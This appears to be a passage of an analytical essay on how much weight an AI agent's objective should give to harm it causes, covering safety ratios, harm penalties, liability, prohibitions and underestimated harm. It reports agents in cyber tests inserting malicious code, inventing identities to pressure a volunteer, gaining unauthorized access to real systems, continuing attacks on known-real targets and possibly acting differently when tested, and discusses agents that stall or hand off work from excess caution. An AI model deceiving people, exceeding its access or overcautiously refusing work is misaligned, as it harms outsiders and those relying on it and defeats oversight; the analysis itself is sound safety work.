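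A high coefficient may also encourage stalling. The penalty for harm applies only when the agent finishes, so the agent may earn more reward by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes if the agent loses reward at every step, future reward counts as much as present reward, and finishing is possible. Their proof does not cover an agent that can wait without losing reward.

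In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed penalties on an agent's impact on its surroundings. They found the early results promising but important design problems unsolved. Alamdari and colleagues ran their experiments in tiny grid worlds, where the agent receives other people's interests as numbers.

### Why the figure for cars does not transfer

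The survey ratio concerns whether to accept a whole fleet, while λ affects each choice an agent makes. Suppose the agent does two kinds of task equally often, and a person would cause 10 units of harm on each.

| | Person | Agent | Safety ratio (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing reports | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Moving money | 10 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 5 |

The agent passes a test that requires a ratio of 4.5. If the developer also puts a weight of 4.5 in the agent's objective, the agent hands over the tasks that involve moving money, because their ratio of 2.9 is below 4.5. Total harm then rises from 4 to 10.5. Requiring a fleet to be safe on average doesn't imply putting this weight in the objective.

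The car ratio also compares a machine with a person doing the same driving, whereas an agent often chooses between doing something and leaving it undone. If no person is available for the task worth 10, an agent with w = 4.5 scores 1 for doing it (10 − 4.5 × 2) and 0 for leaving it, so it does the task. If the task were worth only 8, doing it would score −1 and the agent would leave it, though a careful person who would cause 5 units of harm would go ahead (8 − 5 = 3). The cut-off for w is the reward divided by the harm, and the safety ratio doesn't affect it.

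Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have an agent maximize the outcome minus β times the harm rate, which is the share of people who do worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages, and medication is the reference. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but an average of half the patients do worse than they would on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the harm rate. On these figures, any β above 0.5 makes the agent choose medication at the second stage. If the reference were no treatment, the harm rates could be quite different, and so could the effect of the same β.

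β is a price per person harmed, however badly, while the survey ratio is about deaths or injuries. Agents mostly do other kinds of harm. They can delete files, waste a volunteer's time or deceive someone, and nobody has established how many deleted files are as bad as a broken arm. The survey ratio already differed between deaths and injuries, so there is little reason to expect the same figure to hold for a lost database.

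Another advantage of crash rates is that miles measure exposure for both people and machines. An incident in Britain shows what happens without such a measure. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

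| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate can be given as 8% of runs overall, 21% for Mythos 5, or about one action for every six runs. None of these is a safety ratio, because nobody gave the same challenge to human security testers and counted how often they tried to deceive outsiders. The 19 actions were also not independent, since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The test conditions contributed to the behaviour too, because in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, and AISI had not explicitly told agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

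Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization. That is one in 47,000 runs, while AISI's rate was one in 12, nearly 4,000 times as high. The two rates can't be directly compared as measures of safety, because Anthropic's agents were supposed to have no internet access, and its review counted successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. A run may also last minutes or days. Until testers agree on which events to count and per what unit, there is no human rate to multiply by 4.5.

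### Alternatives to a multiplier

A regulator can be strict about which agents to release and still leave equal weights in their objectives. The agent in the table of tasks would pass a test at a ratio of 4.5 and then do both kinds of work, causing 4 units of harm instead of 20. Testers can reduce the safety margin as evidence builds up, without retraining the agent.

Alamdari and colleagues suggest a test of this kind as an extra safeguard, though not a foolproof one. Developers would run a trained agent through many varied simulations, as engineers do with safety-critical software. By the arithmetic used for robotaxi deaths, the agent would need about 30,000 runs without a serious incident before a tester could be 95% confident that the rate of serious incidents is below one in 10,000 runs.

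Good behaviour in a test may also not carry over to real work. AISI is unsure how far its agents believed the situation was fictional. In Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 correctly inferred that it was on the live internet, then went back to assuming it was in a simulation and continued. An agent that can mistake reality for a test may also recognize a test and behave differently during it.

Fixed prohibitions avoid the exchange rate. A developer can forbid an agent from impersonating people or entering systems without permission, however valuable the task is. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal that agents obey existing law takes this approach. Prohibitions suit acts that are almost always wrong and easy to recognize, and they don't require the agent to estimate harm. They would have worked well in the AISI case, since no cybersecurity exercise justifies deceiving a stranger.

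But an agent can misjudge whether a rule applies. A ban on attacking real systems does little if the agent believes the system is simulated. An agent can also keep attacking after recognizing that its targets are real, as Opus 4.7, an older Claude model, did. Controls outside the agent are more dependable. AISI is now restricting which parts of the internet its agents can reach and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

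Broad prohibitions have the same fault as a high weight. An agent that must never cause any harm will hand the task over to a person, even though the agent is 2.5 times as safe at it, and will stand by whether others cause 4 units of harm or 4,000.

Under liability, the developer chooses the design and pays for the harm it causes. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) warns that developers may "cut corners" if a penalty on side effects makes an agent worse at its main task. Like a car company, a developer who pays for all the harm has a reason to keep the penalty whenever it costs less than the harm it prevents.

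This works only if victims can trace the harm and the developer can pay. The agent in the AISI case used false identities and an anonymity network, so an outsider might never have found out who was running it. The previous section's multiplier for untraced harm would apply to the developer's bill, not to the agent's objective.

The next table shows the total harm in the two invented examples under each approach.

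| Approach | Agent could hand over a task | Agent could cause 1 unit to prevent 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2 | 1 |
| Weight of 4.5 on the agent's own harm | 5 | 4 |
| Test requiring k of at least 2, then equal weights | 2 | 1 |
| Test requiring k of at least 4.5 | 5 until the agent improves | 4 until the agent improves |
| Ban on causing any harm | 5 | 4 |
| Developer pays for all harm the agent causes | 2 | 4, or 1 if courts give credit for harm prevented |

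A very strict test that keeps the agent out of use does as much damage as a high weight, but only until the agent passes. Liability gives a poor result in the last column if courts charge for the 1 unit and ignore the 4, because the developer then has a reason to build an agent that stands by. Tests, narrow prohibitions and liability work well together, since each covers failures the others miss.

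### When the agent underestimates the harm

So far the agent has known how much harm it would do. In practice it has only an estimate, Ĥ. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI perceives in a decision by using the AI's internal model of the world, which may be wrong. If the actual harm is e times the estimate, an agent that should follow the human rate needs the score

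R − λₕ × e × Ĥ.

With e = 4.5, the coefficient and the agent's choice are the same as with a moral premium of 4.5, but the consequences are opposite.

| | Moral premium (w = 4.5, e = 1) | Correction (w = 1, e = 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's estimate of its own harm | 2 | 2 |
| Actual harm if the agent does the task | 2 | 9 |
| Actual harm if a person does it | 5 | 5 |
| Effect of handing the task over | Harm rises by 3 | Harm falls by 4 |

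There are good reasons to expect e to be above 1. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that an agent's model of the world is inevitably incomplete, so its actions can have harmful effects it didn't predict.

Searching through many plans makes this worse, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose every plan does 2 units of harm, and the agent's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If the agent compares ten equally rewarding plans and picks the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will almost always be 1, so the actual harm will be twice what the agent expects. This may matter most on hard tasks. AISI reports that its agent kept looking for new ways through a difficult challenge, and that some of the ways it found involved deceiving people.

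Harm can also be hard to measure after the fact, because nobody sees how the same person would have fared under the other action. In Li and colleagues' method, the harm rate depends on how strongly a person's outcomes under the two actions are correlated, which can't be determined from the data. If an action improves the average outcome by one standard deviation, their formula gives a harm rate of 24% when the correlation is zero and 1% when it is 0.9. These rates differ by much more than a factor of 4.5. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of assumptions, and a cautious developer would use the higher estimates.

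Unlike a moral premium, the correction should shrink as the agent gets better at predicting harm. A developer can check for improvement by comparing the agent's predictions with what happened. The correction should also vary by type of harm, since an agent may predict lost files accurately but badly underestimate the effect of a false message. A person who underestimates harm needs the same correction. If the agent underestimates harm to everyone by the same factor, the correction multiplies both the 1 unit of harm it would cause and the 4 units it would prevent, so the agent still acts.

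A multiplier can't reduce harm that the agent doesn't foresee, because 4.5 times zero is zero. In another of the kitchen experiments, Alamdari and colleagues had an agent cook with peanuts before a person with an allergy used the room. An agent that imagined itself as the next cook cleaned up but didn't disinfect, so the person with the allergy couldn't cook there. Raising the agent's caring coefficient would have changed nothing, because the cook it imagined had no allergy.
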